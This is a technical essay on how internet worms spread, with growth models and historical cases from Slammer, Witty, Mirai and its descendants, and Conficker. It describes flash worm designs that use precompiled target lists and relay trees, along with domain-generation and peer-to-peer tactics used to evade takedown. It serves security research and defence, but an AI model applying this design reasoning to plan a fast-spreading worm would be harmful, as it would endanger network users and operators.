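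*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calls Code Red latency-limited and Slammer bandwidth-limited, because only Slammer's scan rate rose in proportion to the capacity of the link. Weaver and colleagues put that rate at 280 probes per second on a 1 Mbps link and 28,000 on a 100 Mbps link. The highest rate the researchers observed directly was 26,000 probes per second, and they estimated the average across the internet at about 4,000 during early growth.

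Code Red's hosts tried about six addresses per second, so Slammer's scanned nearly 700 times as fast. But Slammer had only about a fifth as many vulnerable hosts, and the growth rate K depends on the product of scan rate and vulnerable hosts. Slammer's growth rate was therefore about 140 times as high, consistent with the paper's description of it as two orders of magnitude faster.

Fast scanning also made less common software a workable target. A worm scanning at Code Red's rate would need four days to infect half of 20,000 vulnerable hosts, which would give owners time to react. At 4,000 probes per second, it would need nine minutes. Moore and colleagues thought that attackers had previously paid little attention to populations of this size because a random probe rarely finds a target. They also warned that Slammer's speed was not unique to UDP. A worm that needs connections could send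 its opening requests at full speed and handle the replies separately, although this would be harder to program.

### Does the doubling time agree with the scan rate?

The formula for K allows a check on these figures. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that K is ln 2 / 8.5, or 0.0815 per second. With N = 75,000, each host must have sent

s = K × 2^32 / N ≈ 4,700 probes per second

The authors' own estimate of 4,000 is about 15 per cent lower, which is good agreement for numbers of this kind. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) even reports an average of exactly 4,700 packets per second from 46 infected machines whose outgoing traffic the researchers could examine. That match is partly luck, because 13 of the machines were at a national laboratory and 33 on a large university campus, and both sites probably had better connections than most.

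The check looks less convincing if 8.5 seconds is really 1/K, as the published rate of 7 new infections per host per minute already suggested. The doubling time would then be 5.9 seconds. A graph in *Inside the Slammer Worm* supports this reading. It fits a logistic curve to the early probe counts and gives K as 6.7 per minute, a doubling time of 6.2 seconds. The 2004 paper, by four of the same six researchers, also supports it by calling 8.5 seconds the "time constant" of the exponential growth, which usually means the time in which something grows by a factor of e.

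| Reading of the estimate | K per minute | Doubling time | Probes per host per second, if N = 75,000 | N, if each host sent 4,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 s is the doubling time | 4.9 | 8.5 s | 4,700 | 88,000 |
| 7 new infections per host per minute | 7 | 5.9 s | 6,700 | 125,000 |

If infections doubled about every six seconds, 75,000 hosts each sending 4,000 probes per second could not have produced the observed growth. There may have been many more vulnerable hosts than the researchers counted, which they thought likely. The average scan rate may also have been higher than 4,000, and neither report explains how they arrived at that figure. The fitted curve is the most direct evidence, and it favours the six-second doubling time. People still cite the published figure of 8.5 seconds. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, writing as MalwareTech,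 uses it as an example of how fast malware spread long before anyone added AI to it.

### Congestion as a brake

With the published doubling time, an unhindered logistic curve that starts from one host reaches half the population after ln(74,999) / K, or 138 seconds, and 90 per cent 27 seconds later. If K is 7 per minute instead, it reaches the halfway point after 96 seconds. At saturation, 75,000 hosts each sending 4,700 probes per second would send a total of 350 million per second.

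The observed total levelled off at around 55 million, less than a sixth of that. The real worm took nearly three minutes to reach this level, but with unhindered growth it would have done so in just under two, with only about 12,000 hosts infected.

Weaver and colleagues say on their slides that the logistic model matched about the first 40 seconds. They presumably counted from when the worm became visible in their data, because a single host would have produced at most about a hundred others in the worm's first 40 seconds, far too few to congest the internet.

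Infected hosts competed for bandwidth. Vern Paxson (2004), in *Re: looking for Slammer infectee access link speeds*, a message to a network operators' mailing list, explained that one infected machine could often fill the link between its site and the rest of the internet. Further infections behind the same link then added nothing to the worm's overall scan rate, so s in the formula for K falls as the epidemic grows. By the time 75,000 hosts were sending a combined 55 million probes per second, each averaged only about 730.

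Kesidis (2005), in *PSU worm modeling and emulation project*, turned this explanation into a model. It divides the vulnerable hosts among M identical sites with C hosts each. The first infected host at a site fills the link, so the site sends σ probes per second however many of its other hosts catch the worm. If Y is the number of sites with at least one infected host, the total scan rate is σY, and Y grows according to

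dY/dt = (σC / 2^32) × Y (M − Y)

This is the logistic equation again, applied to sites instead of hosts. The scan rate stops growing once every site has one infected host, even though most hosts may still be uninfected. Kesidis fitted the model to Slammer with σ = 15,000 and 18 hosts at each of 4,099 sites, which gives a maximum of 61 million probes per second. The results resembled those of an earlier simulation in *Preliminary results using scale-down to explore worm dynamics* (Weaver, Hamadeh and colleagues, 2004), which approximated the internet with a much smaller network. The published version of the model, *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms*, also reports an accurate fit to the total scan rate.

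The fitted values work less well for the first minute, so the simple model is better evidence for why the scan rate levelled off than for how fast it rose. If every early host had sent 15,000 probes per second at 73,784 targets, the worm would have doubled every 2.7 seconds, at least twice as fast as it did. Real sites had links of very different capacities and different numbers of database servers, and Kesidis proposed extending the model to include these differences.

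Once the worm reached its full rate of 55 million random probes per second, each address received one every 78 seconds on average, and 90 per cent of all addresses received at least one within three minutes. The worm took three minutes to reach that rate, so it would have probed 90 per cent of addresses within about six minutes of its release, although hosts behind failed or overloaded links would have escaped for longer. Moore and colleagues gave a little over ten minutes for the same coverage at the same rate, but did not show their calculation. Their instruments could not record when a particular machine became infected, so the well-known claim that the worm infected 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes is inferred from the scan rate, and is probably cautious. Congestion cut the worm's scanning to a sixth of its potential rate but delayed saturation by only a few minutes.

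### A faulty random number generator and the missing victims

Slammer's author tried to use a standard formula for choosing addresses, in which each number determines the next:

x' = (214,013 x + b) mod 2^32

If b is odd, the formula runs through all 2^32 possible values before it repeats. Programming mistakes made b a multiple of four, so the last two binary digits of x never changed, and each copy of the worm could reach at most a quarter of all addresses. Each copy actually reached fewer, because the values split into separate cycles and a copy stayed in the cycle where it started.

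A similar weakness had severely limited the first version of Code Red, whose copies all tried the same addresses. Slammer's copies tried different addresses because each took its starting value from the number of milliseconds since its machine had booted. A copy's chance of starting in a given cycle was proportional to the length of that cycle, so across many thousands of copies, every address was about equally likely to receive a probe. Weaver and colleagues concluded that the mistakes did not limit the spread much.

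Flaws in Slammer's random number generator prevented a full count of its victims, because each infected host scanned only the addresses in one cycle. Monitors never recorded a host whose cycle contained none of their addresses, however long it scanned. With earlier worms, researchers could list every address that probed a large unused network. For Slammer they would have needed monitors in every cycle, and the cycles varied with the version of a Microsoft file on the infected machine.

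The monitored networks were also small, together covering about one address in 16,000. Even a host whose cycle included a proportional share of those addresses would have taken four seconds on average to send its first probe there at 4,000 probes per second, and 22 seconds once congestion had slowed it to 730. These delays are too long for tracing an epidemic that doubles every six to nine seconds. The researchers therefore listed every infected address they saw in the first half hour, without trying to work out when each was infected. About 43 per cent of the addresses were in the United States and 12 per cent in South Korea, similar to the shares for Code Red.

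The total scan rate did not have this problem, because the probes of all copies together covered the internet evenly. The best record of that rate came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that logged every incoming packet. The logging failed for a while after about 2 minutes and 40 seconds, just as the worm was approaching full speed. The other data sets were samples, too coarse to follow changes over a few seconds.

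### Filters that came too late

Slammer was very easy to block because all its packets went to UDP port 1434, which little essential traffic used, and ordinary routers could discard them. Many sites did so within an hour. Weaver and colleagues date the start of a substantial response to two or three hours after the release, which came on a Friday night in the United States. Michael Bacarella posted what was apparently the first public warning to the security mailing list Bugtraq at 07:11 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the worm reached full strength.

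The filters relieved the networks but protected hardly any hosts, because the worm had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine it could reach. Moore and colleagues thought that if the flaw had been in web or domain name software, blocking the port might have done more harm than the worm, because it would have cut off so much legitimate traffic. They also pointed out that operators noticed Slammer because it never stopped scanning. If it had stopped after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

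### Disruption without a payload

Slammer did its harm through its traffic, as it contained no instructions to delete, steal or damage anything. At most sites a single infected server could send more than the outgoing link could carry, which left every other computer at the site without a usable connection. Some routers and switches also crashed, probably because they ran out of memory or processing capacity while handling so many packets to so many new destinations. At the University of California, Berkeley, staff had to reset several switches after removing the infected machines.

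The worm disabled data-entry terminals at the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Airlines cancelled flights. The large backbone networks that connect internet providers mostly kept working, and several monitored links still received probes at the full rate. This fits the explanation of the slowdown, because it means the bottlenecks were mainly at the edges of the internet.

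Slammer also reached the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio, according to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2003). The owner's corporate firewall blocked port 1434, but a consultant's company had a separate line into the corporate network that bypassed the firewall. The worm spread through that line from the consultant's infected server, then reached the plant's network. Computers there slowed down during the morning. At 4:50 p.m. a display of safety readings failed for almost five hours, and soon afterwards the plant's process computer failed for just over six. The control and protection systems kept working, so the regulator did not consider the event significant. The plant's computer engineers had not known about the patch. Since the worm existed only in memory, shutting the server down removed it, and the staff installed the patch before reconnecting the machine.

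### Flash worms: 95 per cent of a million hosts in half a second

Slammer wasted almost all its packets, since only about one in 57,000 went to a vulnerable host. A flash worm would avoid this waste by carrying a list of vulnerable addresses compiled before its release. In 2002 Staniford, Paxson and Weaver estimated that such a worm could infect a million hosts in under 30 seconds. In the 2004 flash worm paper, written with David Moore, they used speeds measured on machines infected with real worms and concluded that they had "grossly over-estimated" the time.

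In their design, the first host sends a copy of the worm to each of n relays. Each copy includes a list of A further addresses, and the relay sends the worm to those. If N is the total number of targets, n is N / (A + 1). Let W be the size of the worm, B the capacity of the first host's link, b that of a relay's link, and L the time that a packet needs to cross the internet. An address takes up four bytes, so the whole infection takes about

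t = n (W + 4A) / B + AW / b + 2L

The first term is the time the first host needs to send all its packets, the second is the time a relay needs to send to its own list, and the third is the travel time for the two journeys. Longer lists mean fewer relays and less work for the first host, but more work for each relay. For a million hosts and a worm of Slammer's size, the best compromise is 9,260 relays with 107 addresses each.

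With the paper's values the three terms come to about 82, 40 and 206 milliseconds, a total of roughly a third of a second. Nearly two thirds of that is travel time, which no improvement in the worm's code would shorten. (The paper gives the relays' capacity as about one megabit per second, apparently a slip for one megabyte. It comes from 1,000 packets of 1,090 bytes per second, and the optimum of 107 addresses follows only from the larger value.)

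This formula uses averages, but real connections vary widely, so Staniford and colleagues ran 100 simulations. They drew the travel times from 182 million measurements made in February 2004, and the relay speeds from the fastest 5 per cent of hosts infected by Witty, a worm released that year. On average, the simulated worm infected 95 per cent of its targets in 510 milliseconds and 99 per cent in 1.2 seconds. The last few targets took longer because some parts of the internet had slow connections. A version of the worm that had to set up a connection with each target infected 95 per cent in 1.3 seconds.

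Nobody has measured such an outbreak. The authors knew of no flash worm in the wild, and the 510 milliseconds depend on conditions that an attacker would have had to arrange:

- The first host can send 750 megabits of worm packets per second. The paper remarks that this might require special network software.
- The attacker has measured the capacity of the targets in advance and picked fast ones as relays.
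- The whole worm fits in one packet, as Slammer did, and needs no reply.
- Every address on the list belongs to a vulnerable host that the worm can reach.

Nicol (2006), in *Top speed of flash worms revisited*, also stressed that the half-second result depends on finding hosts with a lot of spare bandwidth. But under the same assumptions, the simulated worm reached a million hosts nearly twice as fast when hosts sent their packets in an order based on the known travel times.

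A list of a million addresses would start to go out of date as soon as the attacker had compiled it, because people patch machines, move them and switch them off. The two-step design tolerates this fairly well. If 10 per cent of the listed addresses are not vulnerable, the worm also misses about 10 per cent of the vulnerable hosts, because the relays meant to infect them failed. In a design where each host infects only two others, the infection has to pass through some twenty generations, and an error near the start cuts off every host further down that branch. With 20 per cent of the list wrong, that worm would infect almost no hosts. The list might also include decoys that defenders have set up to detect attacks, which an attacker cannot easily distinguish from real servers. But even an early alarm from a decoy would leave less than a second to stop the worm everywhere else, so the authors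 thought that defenders' best hope was to keep attackers from getting such a list.

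## Witty (2004) and Mirai (2016): worms that kept losing their hosts

Code Red and Slammer spread much faster than owners could clean their machines. Witty and Mirai lost hosts quickly even with little cleanup by defenders, because Witty gradually destroyed the data on the machines it infected and Mirai disappeared from a device whenever the device restarted.

### Witty: a small population, infected within 45 minutes

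Witty infected firewall and network-monitoring products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). eEye, which had also published the flaw behind Code Red, announced the ISS flaw on 18 March 2004, when fixed versions were already available. The worm began to spread a day later, on a Friday evening in the United States. Code Red's victims had at least two weeks to install a patch, and Slammer's had six months.

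Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, followed the outbreak through the San Diego telescope and put the number of infected hosts at no more than 12,000. The number of active hosts stopped rising after about 45 minutes, when the worm had reached nearly all the vulnerable hosts.

Like Slammer, Witty fitted into a single UDP packet, and each host sent copies as fast as its connection allowed. Hosts averaged 357 probes per second, and 970 during the peak of the spread. At the higher rate,

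K = 970 × 12,000 / 2^32 = 0.0027 per second

or 9.8 per hour, a doubling time of just over four minutes.

Slammer's speed had already suggested that a fast scanner could spread through a small population, and Witty did. It had about a thirtieth as many vulnerable hosts as Code Red, but each copy sent about 160 times as many probes, so K was more than five times as high. Users of less common software had considered themselves fairly safe from worms. Witty's victims were also more careful than most users, since they all ran security software.

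The scan rate is less certain than the number of hosts. Shannon and Moore give a peak of 11 million probes per second for the whole worm. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found that the telescope's connection was full from about 800 seconds after the release and lost nearly 30 per cent of the packets. After correcting for this, they estimate a total of about 4 million per second, or 330 per host. At that rate the worm would have needed well over an hour to infect half the population, which is too slow to match the observed curve. Hosts probably scanned faster early on and slowed as their links filled, as Slammer's did.

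### A start from more than a hundred hosts

The telescope recorded 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds and 160 after thirty. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy scanning at random had less than a 1 in 10^607 chance of infecting 110 hosts that quickly. They concluded that the attacker had started the worm from a list of vulnerable addresses or from machines already under the attacker's control.

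A worm that starts from I₀ hosts reaches half its population after

ln((N − I₀) / I₀) / K

With K at 9.8 per hour, Witty would take 58 minutes to infect half the vulnerable hosts from one starting host, and 26 minutes from 160. Reaching 90 per cent would take another 14 minutes, for a total of 40 from 160 hosts, close to the observed 45. Each tenfold increase in the starting group saves the same time, ln 10 / K, so a prepared group saves more time for a slow worm than for a fast one. Starting from 160 hosts would have saved Code Red almost three hours.

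Kumar and colleagues tried to find out where the worm had started. Each Witty packet contained enough output from the worm's random number generator for them to work out the generator's full internal state. They could then recalculate the packets a host had sent, including those that never reached the telescope. One source stood out because its packets were all the same size, it scanned only a limited set of addresses, and it appeared at the very beginning. The researchers concluded that the attacker had used this machine, a customer of a European internet provider, to launch the worm, and gave its address to law enforcement.

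This machine scanned only a limited set of addresses, and none of the victims' addresses were in it, so Kumar and colleagues thought the machine must have worked through a prepared list first. They also found that 110 of the earliest hosts were at a single US military site.

Errata Security (2014) disputes that there was a list. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that read all the traffic on a network link, whatever its destination. A sensor that monitors 65,536 addresses is 65,536 times as likely to receive a random probe as a machine with one address. According to Errata Security, the US Army ran such sensors all over its networks but gave them addresses from one block, which made them look like machines at a single base. If so, the early jump was a separate epidemic that spread among sensors in seconds, while the epidemic among ordinary machines took most of an hour.

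The main evidence for this is data left over in the memory of infected hosts, which Witty used to pad its packets to a random length. The launching machine's packets had no padding, so each host it infected directly would have added its own leftover bytes, and later copies would have passed them on. If the launching machine had infected a list of a hundred hosts, there should have been about a hundred different patterns, but Errata Security found two.

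Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected the sensor explanation. They calculated that many of the military machines began scanning before any host had sent a worm packet to their block of 65,536 addresses. But if the sensors monitored networks elsewhere, as Errata Security maintains, this check covered the wrong addresses. The launching machine's limited scanning doesn't rule out the sensor explanation either, because a packet addressed to another machine can infect a sensor. Errata Security acknowledges that the attacker could in theory have forged the leftover bytes. Unless the attacker did so, two patterns are hard to reconcile with a list of 110 hosts, and Witty probably had no prepared group. The effect on the growth curve was the same with or without a prepared group.

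The reconstruction also provided an accidental test of the growth model. Because of a mistake in how the worm generated addresses, it never scanned about 10 per cent of them and scanned another 10 per cent twice as often as the rest. After 1,000 seconds it had infected about a third of its eventual victims at normally scanned addresses. A host scanned twice as often should have escaped with probability (2/3)², so 56 per cent of these hosts should have been infected by then, compared with about half observed.

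### Hosts that did not come back

After every 20,000 packets, Witty picked one of eight disk numbers at random and, if the host had that disk, overwrote about 65 kilobytes at a random position. Most hosts had only one or two disks, so most attempts failed. A host with one disk and an average connection had a block overwritten roughly every seven and a half minutes, or about a hundred blocks in twelve hours. The damage eventually crashed the machine, often permanently. Hosts that sent packets faster also accumulated damage faster, because the worm timed its disk writes by packet count.

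Twelve hours after Witty's release, half of its hosts were inactive. Shannon and Moore attributed this mainly to the disk damage the worm caused, although filtering and cleaning contributed. Network telescope data cannot show whether a machine crashed or was disconnected.

Losing half the hosts in twelve hours is a loss of about 6 per cent per hour, which is tiny compared with a K of 9.8 per hour. If the lost hosts could have been reinfected, the worm would have kept more than 99 per cent of its population. But a machine with a ruined disk could not be reinfected, and hardly any uninfected hosts were left to replace it.

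### Mirai: the first 20 hours

Mirai infected cheap internet-connected devices such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. At first it did this by logging in with factory-set passwords that the devices' owners had never changed. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network of machines that an operator controls through a server. Mirai's operators used it to flood websites and internet companies with traffic.

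In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai from August 2016 to February 2017. They measured its size with a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses and used scans of the whole internet to identify the types of device infected. They collected about a thousand samples of the program from decoy devices and a malware archive. Domain name lookup records helped them distinguish the operators, and companies that had been attacked supplied the attacking machines' addresses.

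Mirai's probes were easy to recognise because each carried its destination address in a field that normally holds a random number. The telescope received 116 billion probes from 55 million addresses. The number of addresses was over ninety times the largest number of devices infected at once, so the researchers counted only the hosts scanning at the start of each hour.

On 1 August 2016, a single machine scanned the internet for about two hours. The Mirai botnet appeared about 40 minutes after the scan ended, with 834 devices scanning in the first minute. It had infected 11,000 devices after 10 minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. "Understanding the Mirai Botnet" gives the initial doubling time as 76 minutes in one place and 75 in another.

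The doubling time of 76 minutes does not match the counts. The number of hosts doubled every two and a half minutes between the first minute and the tenth, and about every eight hours over the rest of the 20 hours. The figure can describe only some stretch when growth was slowing from the first rate to the second.

The worm probably did not cause the initial jump by spreading on its own. A Mirai host that found an open device reported it to a server, and a separate program then installed the malware. The operators could have used the two-hour scan to list open devices and then infected them from their own servers, in which case Mirai did start from a prepared group.

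Even with a doubling time of 76 minutes, Mirai grew only about a third as fast as Code Red. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest this may be because the devices were slow, most login attempts failed, or the servers installing the malware could not keep up. Most devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, compared with 1.5 megabytes for Slammer.

In September 2016 the number of devices infected with Mirai settled between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked near 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers, which gave the worm more devices to infect. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and by late February 2017 about 100,000 infected devices remained.

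### Why the number levelled off below N

Mirai ran only in memory, so a restart removed it but left the password unchanged. The growth equation with disinfection therefore applies, with restarts now the main part of the loss rate d. Written for the number of infected devices, I, instead of their share, it is

dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N) − d I

As before, infections and losses balance at I = N(1 − d/K), which is below N whenever devices lose the infection at all. This plateau can also be expressed in times that researchers can measure. An infection lasts L = 1/d on average. At the plateau, an uninfected device catches the worm at a rate of K I/N, which equals K − d, so it waits W = 1/(K − d) on average. Substituting these gives

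I/N = L / (L + W)

The infected share of the population is therefore the share of its time that an average device spends infected.

Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, measured both times in early 2018, using a weakness in Mirai's random number generator to work out when each infection had begun. Routers stayed infected for 12 hours on average, and devices that were reinfected caught the malware again after an average of 33 hours. With these values the plateau would be 12/45, or 27 per cent, of N. This figure is only an illustration, because both times varied enormously and the 33-hour average excludes devices that were never reinfected.

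On an average day 27,182 devices became infected and 26,757 lost the infection. Griffioen calculated that each infection led to 1.0033 others, and concluded that Mirai could barely sustain itself. But on any plateau each infection leads to about one other, however fast the worm would spread among uninfected devices. The two average times better indicate that potential, and they imply a K/d of about 1.4, a little above the threshold.

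Mirai may not have been above it at all. Griffioen, in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, concluded that these botnets would have died out if operators had not kept adding hosts from their own servers. If operators add b devices per day, the equation becomes

dI/dt = K I (1 − I/N) − d I + b

When K is smaller than d, the worm cannot sustain itself, but the number of infected devices still settles at about b / (d − K), if that is small compared with N. For example, if devices stay infected for half a day (d = 2 per day) and K is 1.5 per day, an operator who adds 1,000 devices a day will have about 2,000 infected at any time. A steady number of infected devices therefore doesn't prove that a worm can sustain itself.

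### Rival strains on the same devices

On 30 September 2016 someone published Mirai's source code, and other operators began building their own versions. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. By mid-October newer botnets had overtaken the original in the lookup records of a large American provider. Griffioen counted 39 variants in early 2018.

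Most variants shut down competing malware on a device and closed the service through which they had entered. A rival usually had to wait for a restart, although 8.9 per cent of infected devices did carry several variants at once. For strain number i, with I still the total number of infected devices, the balance is

dI_i/dt = K_i I_i (1 − I/N) − d_i I_i

If all strains have the same K and d, adding their equations gives the single-worm equation, so competition divides the plateau between the strains without changing its height. If K and d differ, the strain with the highest ratio K_i/d_i should eventually displace the others, because it can still grow when the uninfected share is too small for the others to grow.

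No strain had displaced the others by 2018. Griffioen's decoys recorded 75,249 hosts with the variant Miori, 62,235 with one that still used the name Mirai, and 23,487 with Josho. The strains coexisted partly because they could not all infect exactly the same devices. When Masuta's operator added the factory password of an old video recorder, the strain grew from 810 to 3,455 hosts in Vietnam in a day. Loss rates also depended on the combination of strain and device. At one provider, devices with Masuta restarted after 32 minutes on average, while infections with another strain, Hajime, lasted nine times as long as the provider's average. Griffioen suspected that some malware was crashing the devices it ran on.

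Strains also recovered their own lost hosts quickly. The same strain reinfected a device in an hour and a half on average, probably because the control server had kept the working password. Larger botnets tended to take over devices faster. Griffioen attributes half of the difference between strains to size, but the reported correlation of −0.50 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

### How many devices were really reinfected

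The plateau equation assumes that every restarted device can be reinfected. Griffioen's data partly support this, since 88.5 per cent of new infections were on devices that malware had exploited before. However, a large share of devices were never reinfected after losing the malware.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, found even fewer reinfections when they followed 220 infected customers of a European internet provider. In their laboratory, real devices caught Mirai again within minutes of being cleaned. Yet only 5 per cent of the customers who had got rid of it were infected again in the next five months. Changing addresses cannot explain this, because nearly all the customers kept the same address throughout. The researchers considered several other explanations and found none satisfactory.

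Between 58 and 74 per cent of infected customers who received no warning from their internet provider lost the infection anyway. Email warnings made no measurable difference, but when the provider cut customers off from most of the internet until they responded, 92 per cent were clean within 14 days. Many had done the wrong thing, such as running antivirus software on a PC when the infected device was a camera.

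If these customers were typical, only a minority of devices caught Mirai repeatedly, and the plateau depended on those devices, newly connected ones and installations by the botnet's operators. Devices that leave permanently reduce N, which lowers the plateau. This may partly explain the fall to 100,000 hosts by February 2017, but the losses were so concentrated that network operators probably intervened too. Telefónica Colombia alone went from about 39,000 infected devices to fewer than 1,000.

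### Descendants with millions of hosts

Ten years after Mirai appeared, its approach still works. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* describes factory-set passwords as a persistent weakness that attackers widely exploit. Aisuru, a botnet usually classed as a Mirai descendant, appeared in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025.

Aisuru's operators used it to start a variant called Kimwolf in October 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), so Kimwolf began with a large group of hosts. It could also infect devices behind home routers, which Mirai's scanning could not normally reach, and this greatly enlarged the vulnerable population. CyberScoop reports that Kimwolf's operators reached these devices by abusing residential proxy networks, which route paying customers' traffic through devices in other people's homes. The security firm Synthient disclosed the weakness on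 2 January 2026, which slowed Kimwolf somewhat but did not stop it.

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The four had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). The department does not say whether the devices were all infected at the same time, so the total is not directly comparable with Mirai's peak of 600,000. The authorities seized domains and servers that the operators used to control the devices, but the seizures did not repair the devices. In May, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Canadian police had arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running Kimwolf.

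## Conficker (2008 to the present): a decline lasting years

Conficker is a worm that began spreading in November 2008 and infected several million Windows computers. Within about six months, defenders had largely cut its authors off from those computers, much as the authorities did with Kimwolf in 2026, but the worm remained on them. Sinkholes logged the infected computers for almost six years, providing an unusually long record of how an infected population shrinks after its operators lose control of it.

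### From one route of infection to three

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 23 October 2008, ahead of its usual schedule because attackers were already exploiting it. The worm appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, quotes an estimate that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

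The first night gives a rough growth rate. On 20 November about 3,000 computers an hour were probing addresses monitored by the research institute SRI International, nearly all of them because of older malware. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 by 9 a.m. the next day. That is a 38-fold increase in 15 hours, or a doubling every 2.9 hours on average. The number of computers infected with Conficker must have doubled faster, because they made up very little of the initial 3,000. Even so, the worm probably spread several times more slowly than Code Red, whose infections doubled every 23 to 26 minutes.

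Conficker used little bandwidth, which helped it escape notice. If there were a million vulnerable hosts and the number of infections doubled every two hours, the formula s = K × 2^32 / N gives about 0.4 probes per second from each infected host, compared with about 4,000 for Slammer. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes random scanning of the whole internet, and the first version also spread within company networks, where that assumption fits poorly. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014) describes the San Diego telescope's records as the only public data on the initial outbreak.

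Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) reverse-engineered the first two versions at SRI in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*. Version A spread only through the Windows flaw. Version B, which appeared on 29 December, also tried more than 240 common passwords on other computers in the same network and copied itself to removable drives. When someone plugged in such a drive, Windows displayed an option labelled "Open folder to view files" that started the worm when selected. Patching alone no longer protected a computer, and people could now carry the worm past firewalls on removable drives.

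The new routes changed the pattern of growth. In SRI's records, scanning by version A had levelled off almost immediately, as scanning by earlier worms had. After version B arrived, the traffic kept rising and followed a strong daily cycle, which the researchers attributed partly to people carrying drives between machines.

Conficker was also harder to remove than Code Red or Mirai. A restart cleared those worms from memory, but Conficker installed itself as a Windows service that started with the computer. Version B shut down antivirus programs that might have removed it automatically, and infected machines could not reach many security companies' websites.

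About 97 per cent of the addresses in SRI's census belonged to computers running Windows XP. China had 25 per cent of the addresses and Brazil 10 per cent. The United States had less than 2 per cent, compared with 44 per cent of Code Red's hosts. Porras and colleagues noted that the worm was common where many people used unlicensed copies of Windows and seldom installed patches. Version A avoided computers with Ukrainian addresses or keyboards. Version B dropped this restriction, and SRI counted seven times as many Ukrainian addresses for B as for A.

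### The contest over domain names

Every copy of version A calculated 250 domain names a day from the date and tried to contact each one for instructions. Version B did the same with a different list. The worm's creators needed to register only one name to reach every online computer infected with a given version, whereas defenders had to hold all 250 to block them. Defenders who registered a name could count the infected computers that contacted it. They could not use it to send those computers a program that removed the worm, because the computers would run a downloaded file only if it carried the creators' digital signature.

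Researchers soon worked out how to calculate the domain names in advance, and some began registering them by hand, though cost was a serious obstacle. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had registered the domain names of another botnet, Srizbi, which kept its operators from regaining control, but the company could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks.

The companies that run .com and other top-level domains joined Microsoft and independent researchers in what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February 2009, it had secured every domain name on the worm's lists for the next ten days.

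Conficker's creators reacted quickly. On 16 February SRI received a variant that researchers called B++. It added 39 subroutines and changed only 3 of version B's 297, but infected computers could now accept signed files directly from other machines, without using a domain name. Version C followed within weeks. From 1 April it was to generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 top-level domains, most of them national. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to cooperate, and the great majority did.

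Version C reached computers as an update to earlier versions. Some machines received it on 5 March, and more did after the group failed to register two domain names on 10 and 17 March. In all, the worm's authors moved nearly a million computers to the new version.

The longer list of domain names made the defenders' work much harder but was of limited use to the worm's authors. Each computer tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so controlling one name would have reached 1 per cent of the infected machines online that day. Reaching half would have taken about 69 names. Some members of the group thought the list was a diversion and worried more about version C's peer-to-peer function, which let infected machines pass updates to one another.

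The group blocked the names on 1 April, and nothing happened. About a week later the worm's authors used the peer-to-peer function to distribute version E, which installed a program for sending spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. Asghari and colleagues report that close to a million people bought the fake software, at $50 to $100 each. Version E removed itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group knew of no later update and no larger use of the botnet.

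The worm kept spreading after its authors were cut off, because it could scan for and infect computers without instructions. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was infecting 50,000 computers a day, including some that had been infected before. Members of the Working Group regarded preventing the authors from controlling the infected computers as their greatest success, and their inability to clean those computers as their greatest failure.

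Later operations have faced similar problems. A peer-to-peer botnet does not depend on a list of domain names that defenders can register. Arghire (2026) reports in *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* that an international operation manipulated Sality's lists of peers instead. Seizing a worm's servers may not stop it permanently. According to Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026), Retadup, whose servers the police seized in 2019, is distributing other malware again.

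### Under one million or over ten million

Published estimates of Conficker's size differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because they count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 10.5 million addresses | Every address that Porras and colleagues had recorded by early 2009 |
| Under 1 million hosts (A) and under 3 million (B) | Their estimates of active hosts, based on addresses seen within a few days |
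| 15 million computers | An estimate of the peak by the security company F-Secure |
| 5 to 13 million computers | The Working Group's range for late 2009, from about 6 million addresses |
| About 2 million computers | An estimate for 2011, from 4 million addresses a day |

The first two rows come from Porras and colleagues. Version A contacted their servers from a steady 500,000 or so addresses a day, but the cumulative total grew by about 100,000 a day. They suspected that much of this growth came from hosts they had already counted under other addresses, so they treated the three-day total of about a million as a reasonable upper bound. Changing addresses inflate the count far more over a full year, and the sinkhole logs that Asghari and colleagues used contain 223 million different addresses for 2009 alone.

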